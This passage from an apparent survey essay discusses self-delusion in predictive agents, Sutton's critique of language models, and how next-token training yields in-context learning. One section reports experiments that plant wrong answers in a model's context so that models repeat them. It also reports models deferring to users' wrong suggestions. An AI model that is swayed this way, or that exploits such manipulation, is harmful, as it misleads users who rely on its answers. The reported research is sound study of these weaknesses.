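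Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and have the agent include itself in its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which describes both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. The agent's overall prediction $\rho$ is a weighted average over universes, and it has two parts:

$$\rho(a_t \mid \text{history}) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t).$$

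The left-hand part predicts the agent's next action and serves as its self-model. The right-hand part predicts the next observation, $e_t$. The agent updates its weights on both actions and observations.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that both parts converge to the truth with probability 1 if the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give every possible history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. For an agent that plans the best response to its beliefs, they also require those beliefs to give every history a probability above zero, so that predictions about untried actions are defined.

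The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs, so its hypotheses have to include an agent with beliefs about those same hypotheses. Joint AIXI fails this condition because its behaviour is harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of universes that meets the condition and prove that a suitable predictor exists. Their result is about ideal agents, and nobody has shown that a trained transformer has a grain of truth about itself.

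In the box example, this framework suggests that self-delusion is a mistake in the agent's self-model. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to knowing where the prize is and 0.1 to picking at random. It then expects a prize with probability 0.95. When the agent finds its first frog, it can rule out that it knows. From then on, the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ describes a player who tosses a coin. This factor equals 1/2 wherever the prize is, so it cancels, and the agent gets the right answer without treating its actions specially. The original model went wrong because it applied the expert's version of this factor to its own choice.

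Unlike Ortega and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues deliberately let agents treat their own actions as evidence. They do this partly because today's models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities, which don't easily allow for interventions, and partly because it can help agents cooperate. If an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its choice to cooperate is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the agent should act on that evidence, but the example shows that an agent that always ignored its own actions as evidence would lose information in some cases.

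### Whether current models make the error

If a model's only new input is its own earlier answer to a question, it shouldn't become more confident in that answer. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Pigeonholing*. They gave seven small open models multiple-choice science questions, inserted a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's answer in earlier turns, and asked again. They measured the spread of 50 new answers by entropy, which is 2 bits if all four options are equally likely and 0 if the model always picks the same one. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, entropy fell from 0.86 to 0.46 after two planted answers, to 0.20 after five and to 0 after ten. It also fell in the other six models, and after ten planted answers, at least three-quarters of their wrong answers repeated the planted option.

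Larger models were also vulnerable. On spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 37 per cent of their accuracy on average when the context contained wrong answers presented as their own, and 39 per cent when a user suggested the wrong answer. Some deference to users makes sense because a user might know something the model doesn't, but the model's own earlier guess adds no information. On controversial questions, the models switched to the opposite view 28 per cent of the time when the context presented it as their own earlier view, and 18 per cent when a user held it.

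Self-delusion would look like this, but so would simple copying. Text that gives the same answer five times will probably give it a sixth time, and a model can learn that pattern without inferring anything about hidden facts. The models also hadn't written the planted answers, so they may have treated them as information from someone else.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in a task with a new question each turn. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors.

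Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and attribute it to the model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation. A page with many wrong sums will probably contain more of them, so a good predictor of such pages should make mistakes. The hidden fact here would be how careful the writer is. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, got worse as the share of errors rose.

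Reasoning did remove this effect in this task. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have ignored the history, since their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Deleting older turns also helped models that didn't reason, which makes the second explanation plausible. Asking models to check their previous total at each turn helped much less, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

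But reasoning training doesn't remove the problem in general. Planted answers misled Gemini 2.5 Pro while it was reasoning with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The results may differ because the running-total task lets a model work out each step afresh, whereas Nam and colleagues repeated a question whose supposed answer was already in the context. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026.

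Training models specifically to handle bad contexts helps. Nam and colleagues trained three small models with ordinary reinforcement learning and found little improvement on such contexts. They then put wrong answers into the training contexts and rewarded the models for answering correctly anyway. On social reasoning questions with three planted mistakes, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 15 per cent before training, 25 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 63 per cent after training with wrong answers in the contexts. This resembles counterfactual teaching because the history contains a bad action and the training signal comes from the right one. The gains didn't reliably carry over to correcting a model's own mistakes over several attempts.

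Experiments with planted errors show that models are vulnerable, but they don't measure how much harm a model's own words normally do. Models solve maths problems less well when users reveal them piece by piece than when they give them all at once. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting the models' earlier replies restored part of the lost performance. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced between 70 and 90 per cent of errors in such conversations to earlier replies, but that figure counts only failures. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) neutralised the model's earlier replies in 2,973 pairs of conversations, and the average gain was only 0.027. The harm may be concentrated in conversations that have already gone wrong.

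Earlier mistakes can be useful if the record also shows what followed. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error in a task recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5 per cent of errors of a different type. In principle, an agent should learn this way, from the effects of its actions. The comparison doesn't prove that the first recovery caused the later ones, because some types of error may just be easier to fix.

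### Compounding errors and failures of teacher forcing

The objection that small errors add up over a long output is a separate one. Its best-known form is a 2023 slide by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues turn the calculation around to find how many steps a model can complete with a success rate $s$ if it gets each step right with probability $p$:

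$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99 per cent the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent to 693, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers from a list in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy, which under this formula implies at most about one error in 10,000 steps.

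The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. It therefore underestimates errors when self-conditioning occurs and overestimates them when the model recovers. More importantly, errors can only compound if the predictor makes some, and the model in the prize-or-frog game makes none because it predicts the expert perfectly.

Self-delusion also can't explain why teacher forcing failed in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle, because the prompt contains the whole map and the demonstrator has no private information. After training on 200,000 examples, the models still picked the first step at random, so with five paths they were right about one time in five.

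To check that the models had learned only to look up the next step, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first step. The models nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Once a model has learned this shortcut, it can learn to plan only from predicting the first step. That signal is very weak, because the model has to trace the whole path correctly before its guess at the first step improves.

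Changing the training fixed the problem in some cases. When the researchers replaced the recorded answer in the input with uninformative tokens, leaving nothing to look up, some models learned the easier maps. When the models had to list the path backwards from the goal, even small ones trained from scratch could solve the puzzle. This training still used next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the failure depends on the order in which the answer appears in the data. A follow-up, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), notes that the original models did no better than chance even with only two short paths. The same failure may occur in richer planning tasks, such as writing a story whose backstory has to set up its ending, but this is still a conjecture.

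## The argument that learning needs goals and consequences

Training on its own attempts can cure a model of self-delusion, so a model evidently learns something from the consequences of its actions that it can't get from an expert's records. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, draws a much stronger conclusion. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models don't learn from experience at all and are the wrong place to start. By experience he means what happens in the learner's own life: it does something, sees what follows and learns from that. He makes four claims about language models:

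- They predict what a person would say, not what the world will do.
- They have no goal, so nothing they say is right or wrong.
- Unexpected events don't change them.
- They learn from examples of what to do, which ordinary life doesn't provide.

### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton says that people have a model of the world and that a language model only mimics people. A world model in his sense predicts what will happen if you take an action. His examples include physics and how to travel from California to Edmonton.

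Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if someone asks it to. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model won't be surprised if the reply is different. That answer relies on his separate claim about surprise.

The empirical claim that models predict only people is too strong as a description of pretraining. A forum thread contains both a question and its reply, and the next-token loss covers both. Pretraining text also includes match results, laboratory reports and the error messages that followed a command. A base model does lack a record of what followed its own actions, and in the prize-and-frog game, predicting the expert perfectly did not make up for that. But training the model on its own attempts and their outcomes supplies that record, so this part of Sutton's case applies mainly to base models.

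Patel replied the next month in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, calling the dispute over the term "world model" semantic. He argues that if a system can teach someone biology and history, denying that it has a world model means defining the term by how the system acquired the model instead of by what it can do. He thinks the important question is whether a model of people helps a system start learning from the world. He is right about that, but the dispute isn't only about words, because the two kinds of model give different probabilities for the frog.

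Scott Alexander defends prediction more broadly in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026). According to predictive coding, a theory related to active inference, the brain learns by adjusting its connections when it wrongly predicts its next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but nobody concludes that the child is merely predicting sounds. Alexander thinks people who say language models merely predict tokens confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

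His best evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Although the task is purely next-token prediction, the network solves it this way rather than by looking up which token usually follows which.

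This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training task that a model can't understand anything. It doesn't answer Sutton, because a brain's sensory input includes the results of its own movements, and a brain keeps adjusting its connections throughout life. Alexander calls predictive coding a close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction, and he leaves the differences between tokens and sense data for another essay.

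### Goals and right answers

Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A learner with a goal can tell during ordinary activity whether an action was good, because it gets a reward or doesn't. In Sutton's view, nothing defines whether a language model's output was the right one.

When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is the goal, Sutton replied that predicting tokens doesn't influence them. Teacher forcing supports this conceptual point, so pretraining has no goal under Sutton's definition.

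Sutton goes further and rejects Patel's argument that pretraining gives a model a prior, meaning initial knowledge that later learning can build on. He says that a prior has to be a first guess at some truth, and that the language-model framework contains no truth to guess at. But a later stage of training can supply the goal, and what the model learned before then may still help the model reach it.

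Patel's example is mathematics, where reinforcement learning helped models reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He says that nobody could have trained a model to do this from scratch. This is because reinforcement learning works only if the model already gets some answers right. If it writes eight answers to a problem and all are wrong, they all score the average and the model learns nothing from that training step. With eight attempts per problem, a model that is right a quarter of the time will get at least one right answer on 90 per cent of problems, since $1 - 0.75^8 = 0.90$. A model that is right once in a million attempts will get one on about 1 problem in 125,000.

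In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) praise AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof follows the same pattern. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Sutton accepted that such a system has, in some way, the goal of finding a proof, but he gave two reasons for not generalising from it. First, the consequences of a step in a proof can be computed, while those of an action in the physical world have to be learned. Second, he said that although people could in principle start with human knowledge, in practice they become attached to it, and methods that scale with computation overtake theirs.

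Go is the standard example for this argument. David Silver led the work on DeepMind's Go programs. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, reports that dropping human games raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the stronger player would be expected to score about 99.9 per cent. Patel replies that the earlier AlphaGo was already superhuman, even though it started by learning from human games. He also notes that the later AlphaZero had a different architecture, so comparing such programs doesn't isolate the effect of the human data. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind did not progress from simulation to open-ended problems.

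The claim that models have no goal is therefore true, at most, of base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. For post-trained models, Silver and Sutton object more narrowly to the source of the reward. In preference training, a rater usually picks the better answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits performance, because the model can't discover a good strategy that raters undervalue. They want grounded rewards, which measure consequences. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging, but human feedback can be grounded if the person eats the cake and reports how it tasted.

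Part of Sutton's argument still applies even when a checker tests the outcome. In his summary of Sutton's view, Patel points out that people build the environments for this training to teach skills they have chosen in advance. The model has a goal but little control over what it explores.

### Surprise and frozen weights

Sutton thinks a system really predicts something only if it changes when the prediction fails, and he told Patel that language models don't change in this way. Patel answered that they do within the context window. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and try another.

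Sutton did not accept this, but a footnote in his own paper with Silver defines reinforcement learning as adapting behaviour through interaction with an environment, and says that the adaptation may happen "by any means", including in context. By that definition, the claim that "surprise doesn't change them" is false of models' behaviour. It is true of the weights of most models in use, including post-trained ones, but only because developers choose to freeze those weights.

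By 2026 Sutton was making the narrower claim. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia, an interviewer mentioned that assistants store memories and learn in context, and Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." Javed, his former student and now his business partner, said that new context changes the model's state but not the model. To show what he thinks is missing, Javed described people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

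Javed allows for exceptions, such as the coding tool Cursor, which has updated the weights of its autocomplete model using data from its users. He counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with thousands of other users.

They think learning must continue because of what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, so training can't prepare a model for every workplace and client it will meet. This is a strong argument for learning during use, but it doesn't show that the learning must be stored in the weights. Notes or a long context might hold enough, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

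Patel agrees that something important is missing. The result of a long task tells the model very little if all it learns is whether it succeeded. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the result carries on average

$$-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 - \tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 = 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

even if the attempt took tens of thousands of tokens. Sutton's solution is for the agent to learn from everything it observes, by predicting what will follow its actions and correcting the prediction. In other words, he would fill the gap with more prediction.

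The obvious way to do this with a language model is to fine-tune it on all the tokens it observes, but Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest version works badly. One reason, according to Javed, is that updating a whole network on a single example damages what it already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move, and keep adding new units with random weights to preserve the network's ability to learn. Javed doubts this would work on an existing model and thinks developers would have to train a new one with these methods from the start. Patel suggests letting the model decide when to fine-tune itself and using reinforcement learning to reward it for doing so well, though he says he doesn't know whether this would work.

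### Examples of what to do

Sutton also claims that supervised learning, in which the learner sees the correct output for each input, doesn't occur in nature. "Squirrels don't go to school," he told Patel. Patel replied that children imitate adults. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that no individual could work out all the steps of finding, killing and safely preparing a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to prediction and trial and error.

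Sutton gave a better argument in the 2026 podcast. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can show the pupil which muscles to move to say "Paris". The pupil hears a sound and has to discover the movements that produce it. Javed added that he would make a different sound if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does.

This is an empirical claim about animals, and it may well be right. It doesn't carry over to language models, because they read and write the same tokens. For a model, the word "Paris" in a text is an exact example of the output to produce. Pretraining therefore does differ from animal learning, but this doesn't show that a machine has to learn as animals do. Sutton himself calls animal learning a source of inspiration and not a constraint.

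Patel also questions whether imitation and reinforcement learning are so different. He describes next-token training as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. Suppose a model picks a token at random from its own predictions and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded token $x^*$, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is $p_\theta(x^*)$, and the gradient that raises this reward is

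$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x^*) = p_\theta(x^*)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^*).$$

The last factor is the gradient that next-token training follows, so both methods push the weights in the same direction. The push from the reward is weaker when the recorded token is improbable. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the push is a fifth as strong as in next-token training.

The methods differ when a context has more than one continuation. The reward is highest when the model always picks the most common one, whereas the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each one occurs. The comparison also omits what Sutton cares about most, the effect of a learner's choices on what it sees next, because each episode is only one token long.

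### Where the two sides part

Sutton objects to training on other people's words and to freezing the weights afterwards, but not to prediction itself. He told Patel that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control. His lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, list predictive learning and reinforcement learning as involving experience, but exclude supervised learning because it uses "special training data". A model that kept updating its weights by applying the next-token loss to its own observations would be doing predictive learning in his sense, though it would still need rewards to choose its actions.

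Silver and Sutton propose an agent whose experience would form a single stream lasting months or years. It would act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and it would plan using a model of its actions' effects. For instance, a health assistant might predict how recommending a gym would affect a user's sleep and heart rate, then correct its model after receiving the measurements. Its reward could combine such measurements in a formula based on what the user asked for, and the formula would be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.

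Silver and Sutton think that an agent that learns only by imitating people would be stuck with the assumptions of their time. An agent trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago might explain a physical problem in religious terms, and it would need experiments to find out that it was wrong. This argument is plausible for a system that only imitates, but it applies much less to a pretrained model that can also run experiments and learn from them.

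Sutton remains as critical of language models as before. *强化学习之父* (金, 2026) reports that he told a conference in July 2026 that they are limited because they have no goals and can't check facts for themselves. Two days later, according to *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he told reporters that the arrival of agents allows the field to return to learning from experience. That month he and Javed announced a company, Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they need fundamentally new ideas.

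On pretraining, however, the two founders are now fairly close to Patel. Javed says developers can pretrain models as much as they like, and that the big disagreement is about letting models learn afterwards. Sutton says prior knowledge and learning should complement each other, and estimates that skilled use of language makes up 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. Patel expects that even if language models reach human-level intelligence first, the systems those models build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

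Silver has taken a stricter position. He left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Fortune (2026). Huang and Lin, whose firm invested in it, describe the plan as an agent that learns everything from the consequences of its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. If Silver succeeds, he will have shown that general intelligence doesn't need to start from human text. The case for continual learning will be largely unaffected if he fails, because Javed's version allows pretraining.

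## How prediction can produce learning within the context

A network with fixed weights can still learn if the weights contain a procedure for learning. This answers Sutton's objection that language models' weights never change in use. Next-token training rewards such a procedure when the training sequences differ and the start of each sequence helps predict the rest.

### Two coins

Suppose each training sequence records the flips of a single coin. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and half from one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, with no labels to show which coin was used. Before the first flip, the best prediction is a 50 per cent chance of heads.

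Now take 1,000 such sequences. About 500 start with heads, and 450 of those come from the coin that favours heads. That coin lands heads again in 405 of its 450 sequences, and the other coin does so in 5 of its 50. Heads therefore follows heads in 410 cases out of 500, so the best prediction after one head is 0.82. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and it works for longer sequences too:

| Flips so far | Probability that the coin favours heads | Best prediction of heads |
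|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Heads, heads | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Heads, tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A network that always predicted 0.50 would have a loss of 0.69 nats on every flip. The best predictor's average loss is 0.69 on the first flip, 0.47 on the second and 0.41 on the third, and it approaches 0.33, the average loss of someone who knows which coin it is. Training the network to reduce its loss therefore favors updating on what it has read.

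The weights don't have to change between flips for this to happen. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads-favouring coin by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. The network only has to subtract the number of tails from the number of heads and convert the result into a probability. The weights hold this rule, which is the same for every sequence, and the activations hold the count.

### The general argument

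Two years before the work on self-delusion, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the general version. Suppose each sequence comes from a source $\theta$, which occurs in training with probability $P(\theta)$. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

The Bayesian prediction is an average of all the sources' predictions, with each source weighted by its probability given the sequence so far. The training program never has to calculate these weights, because among training sequences that begin the same way, the sources already occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, as they did in the 1,000 coin sequences. A network that matches the next-token frequencies in these sequences therefore makes the Bayesian prediction.

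Ortega and colleagues call this meta-learning, because slow learning in the weights produces a faster way of learning. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, on ten-flip sequences from coins with every possible bias. After $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails, the best prediction of heads is

$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2},$$

so heads-tails and tails-heads should leave the network in the same state. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states, they found a grid very similar to the one this formula implies. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on further prediction and slot-machine tasks. The trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesian ones and had a similar computational structure.

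*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) derives how the loss must fall along the context. The total loss is a sum over positions, and the minimum at each position is the uncertainty that remains about that token once the earlier ones are known. A model minimizes the total only by reaching the minimum at every position. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, that minimum can't rise as the context grows, because extra context never makes the best prediction worse on average. This holds for any architecture that can reach the minimum.

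How much a model learns in context depends on the data. Sequences from a single coin of known bias give nothing to learn, since earlier flips carry no information about later ones. There is much more to learn when sequences come from different sources, so that no one sequence is representative of the whole. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from many coins with evenly spaced biases. As the number of coins grows, the excess loss over someone who knows the coin approaches

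$$\frac{1}{2\ell}$$

nats after $\ell$ flips, for large $\ell$. That is 0.01 nats after 50 flips and 0.005 after 100, and the trained networks came close to this curve.

What a network learns from one sequence also depends on the other sequences in its training. Suppose a network was trained on flips of three coins that land heads 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time, and is now given flips of the fair coin. After one head it predicts heads with probability 0.58, because a head is some evidence for the 75 per cent coin. Its average loss on the fair coin therefore rises from 0.693 to 0.707 before it falls. Riechers and colleagues observed this initial rise in their trained networks. Changing the other two coins would make the fair coin easier or harder to recognise.

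Ordinary text comes from a mix of many sources. A few lines are usually enough to show the language and genre, and a longer passage may reveal the author's opinions. In a toy version of this mix, Riechers and colleagues combined sequences about Mr. Dursley with sequences about Mr. Wonka. A trained model was unsure which name would follow the first "Mr." but predicted later ones confidently. A recurrent network without attention learned this too, as one would expect if the ability comes from the training objective.

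But this argument describes the best predictor, and a given network may not predict as well. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that small transformers matched exact Bayesian predictions to within about a thousandth of a bit on tasks they could not have memorised. Simpler networks of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger.

### Prompts that look unlike the training text

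People often use in-context learning by giving a model a few examples of a task. When GPT-3 was given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it assigned the highest probability to "Polish". It isn't obvious that the general argument covers this, because hardly any document looks like that prompt. A biography follows a person's name and nationality with their occupation, not with another person's name.

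Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved that a predictor can learn from examples in a prompt even though the prompt differs from its training documents. In their setup, each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs how its words follow one another. A predictor of such documents has to infer the concept, and it can infer a prompt's concept in the same way. Each example in the prompt is evidence for the right concept, but the jump to the next example is unlike the training text and adds an error. If the evidence outweighs the error for every rival concept, the predictor's top answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

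If each example is three times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, but the jump before it can favour the rival by a factor of two, each example multiplies the odds of the right concept by at least 1.5. Ten examples therefore multiply them by at least about 58. If the jump could favour the rival by a factor of four, the proof would no longer guarantee that the examples raise these odds.

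Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts. Both transformers and recurrent networks trained on it learned in context, and this depended on the hidden concepts. But larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory doesn't explain. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in training, and that each concept generates text in a simple statistical way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

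### How attention can carry out gradient descent

The Bayesian account describes what a good predictor computes, but not how a transformer computes it. One known mechanism is the induction head, a circuit of two attention layers. The first layer adds to each token information about the token before it. The second finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Mr. Dursley", the circuit predicts "Dursley" when "Mr." appears again.

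von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism that can fit a rule to the examples. Their idea was that a trained transformer runs a small version of gradient descent, the method that trained its own weights, on the context while it reads.

Suppose the context contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new input $x$. One could fit a linear rule $y = Wx$ by minimizing the squared error

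$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2.$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad Wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

An attention layer can compute the same sum. It compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token in the context, then adds up the tokens' "values", each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the new input is the query, the $x_i$ are the keys and the $y_i$ are the values, the result is the prediction above. This requires leaving out the softmax, which normally turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one.

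For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. The matches are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the weighted values add up to 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With a learning rate of 0.4 and two pairs, the layer multiplies this by 0.2 and predicts 6. One step of gradient descent would have found $W = 2$ and made the same prediction, but the layer never stores $W$. With a lower learning rate, one step would give a prediction below 6, and further layers could take further steps.

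This construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer of this kind on random regression problems. Apart from a difference in scale, its weights closely matched the hand-built ones, and the layer behaved like gradient descent even on inputs outside the training range. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and matched an improved version of it. However, all these networks were trained directly on regression problems, so it isn't surprising that they learned to solve them.

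The follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), used next-element prediction. Each training sequence recorded the successive states of a simulated system, and the rule governing the system differed between sequences. The first layer learned to pair each state with the one before it, and later layers fitted a rule to these pairs. As the context grew, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it would with seven steps of the researchers' own algorithm.

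An induction head has the same kind of first layer, but it then finds the closest earlier match and copies what followed it. Fitting a rule worked better than copying when the states had many dimensions, because close matches are rare in that case.

Without further training, the same networks could solve regression problems placed in their context. They did so imperfectly because they had learned to pair every element with the next one, so they paired each question with its answer but also each answer with the following question. Their error even rose over the first few examples. Their success is still good evidence that prediction alone can produce a learning procedure that works on a different task, at least for small networks and simple rules.

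Training doesn't always find the ideal procedure. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) verifies the gradient-descent account under certain conditions on the data, but also proves that the learned procedure recovers the true distribution only if the data meet a stricter condition.

### Evidence from large language models

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) extended the gradient-descent account to off-the-shelf GPT models working on real language tasks. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that this confuses the claim that some set of weights can carry out gradient descent with the claim that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights.

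Shen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the second claim. At the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, the hand-built layer would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's own matrices are far less sparse. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA's answers changed when they reordered the examples. In-context learning also changed the model's output probabilities differently from fine-tuning on the same examples.

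The sparsity argument is fairly weak, since the same computation written in different coordinates could use matrices with few zeros. The evidence on order is better, but it counts more against exact, full-batch gradient descent than against a rough version that gives some examples more weight. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembled both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the label of the most similar examples. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on in-context regression failed when the distribution of the prompts shifted. These failures are evidence against the transformers having learned a general least-squares method, but they don't rule out gradient descent, since a few steps with a learning rate tuned to the training range would also fail under some shifts.

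The newest work suggests that pretrained models use several methods to learn within the context. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models sequences of symbols generated by a hidden state that changes at random. With longer contexts, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knew the true probabilities. None of the algorithms the researchers compared matched the models in all 75 settings. Three kinds of algorithm remained plausible, and the researchers proved that a transformer can implement each, two of them by gradient descent. By changing the models' activations, the researchers also found that the models relied on different internal representations for different kinds of sequence.

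Researchers have also identified some of the components involved by switching them off. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy on new sequences to chance, while switching off the same number of other attention heads had little effect. Learning a task from examples depends more on function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a prompt with no examples can make a model produce antonyms. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) cites a comparison of twelve models by Yin and Steinhardt, in which these heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from a few examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms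 this, but finds that induction heads matter more for predicting tokens late in a text.

Researchers can test whether a model's predictions follow Bayes' rule without knowing the mechanism behind them. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models broadly follow the rule when they read a series of coin flips, and that most of the error came from poor starting assumptions. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 100 flips each from coins of three biases. The predictions moved in the right direction, but those of small models often moved too little and those of large models too far.

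These departures don't refute the general argument, which concerns the mix of sequences in training. Samanta and colleagues compared the models with a reasoner who starts out thinking every bias is equally likely. Most coins people write about are fair, so we shouldn't expect a predictor of human text to start with that assumption. That might explain why small models stay near 0.50, though not why large ones overshoot. All seven models had also been through post-training, which can damage calibration.

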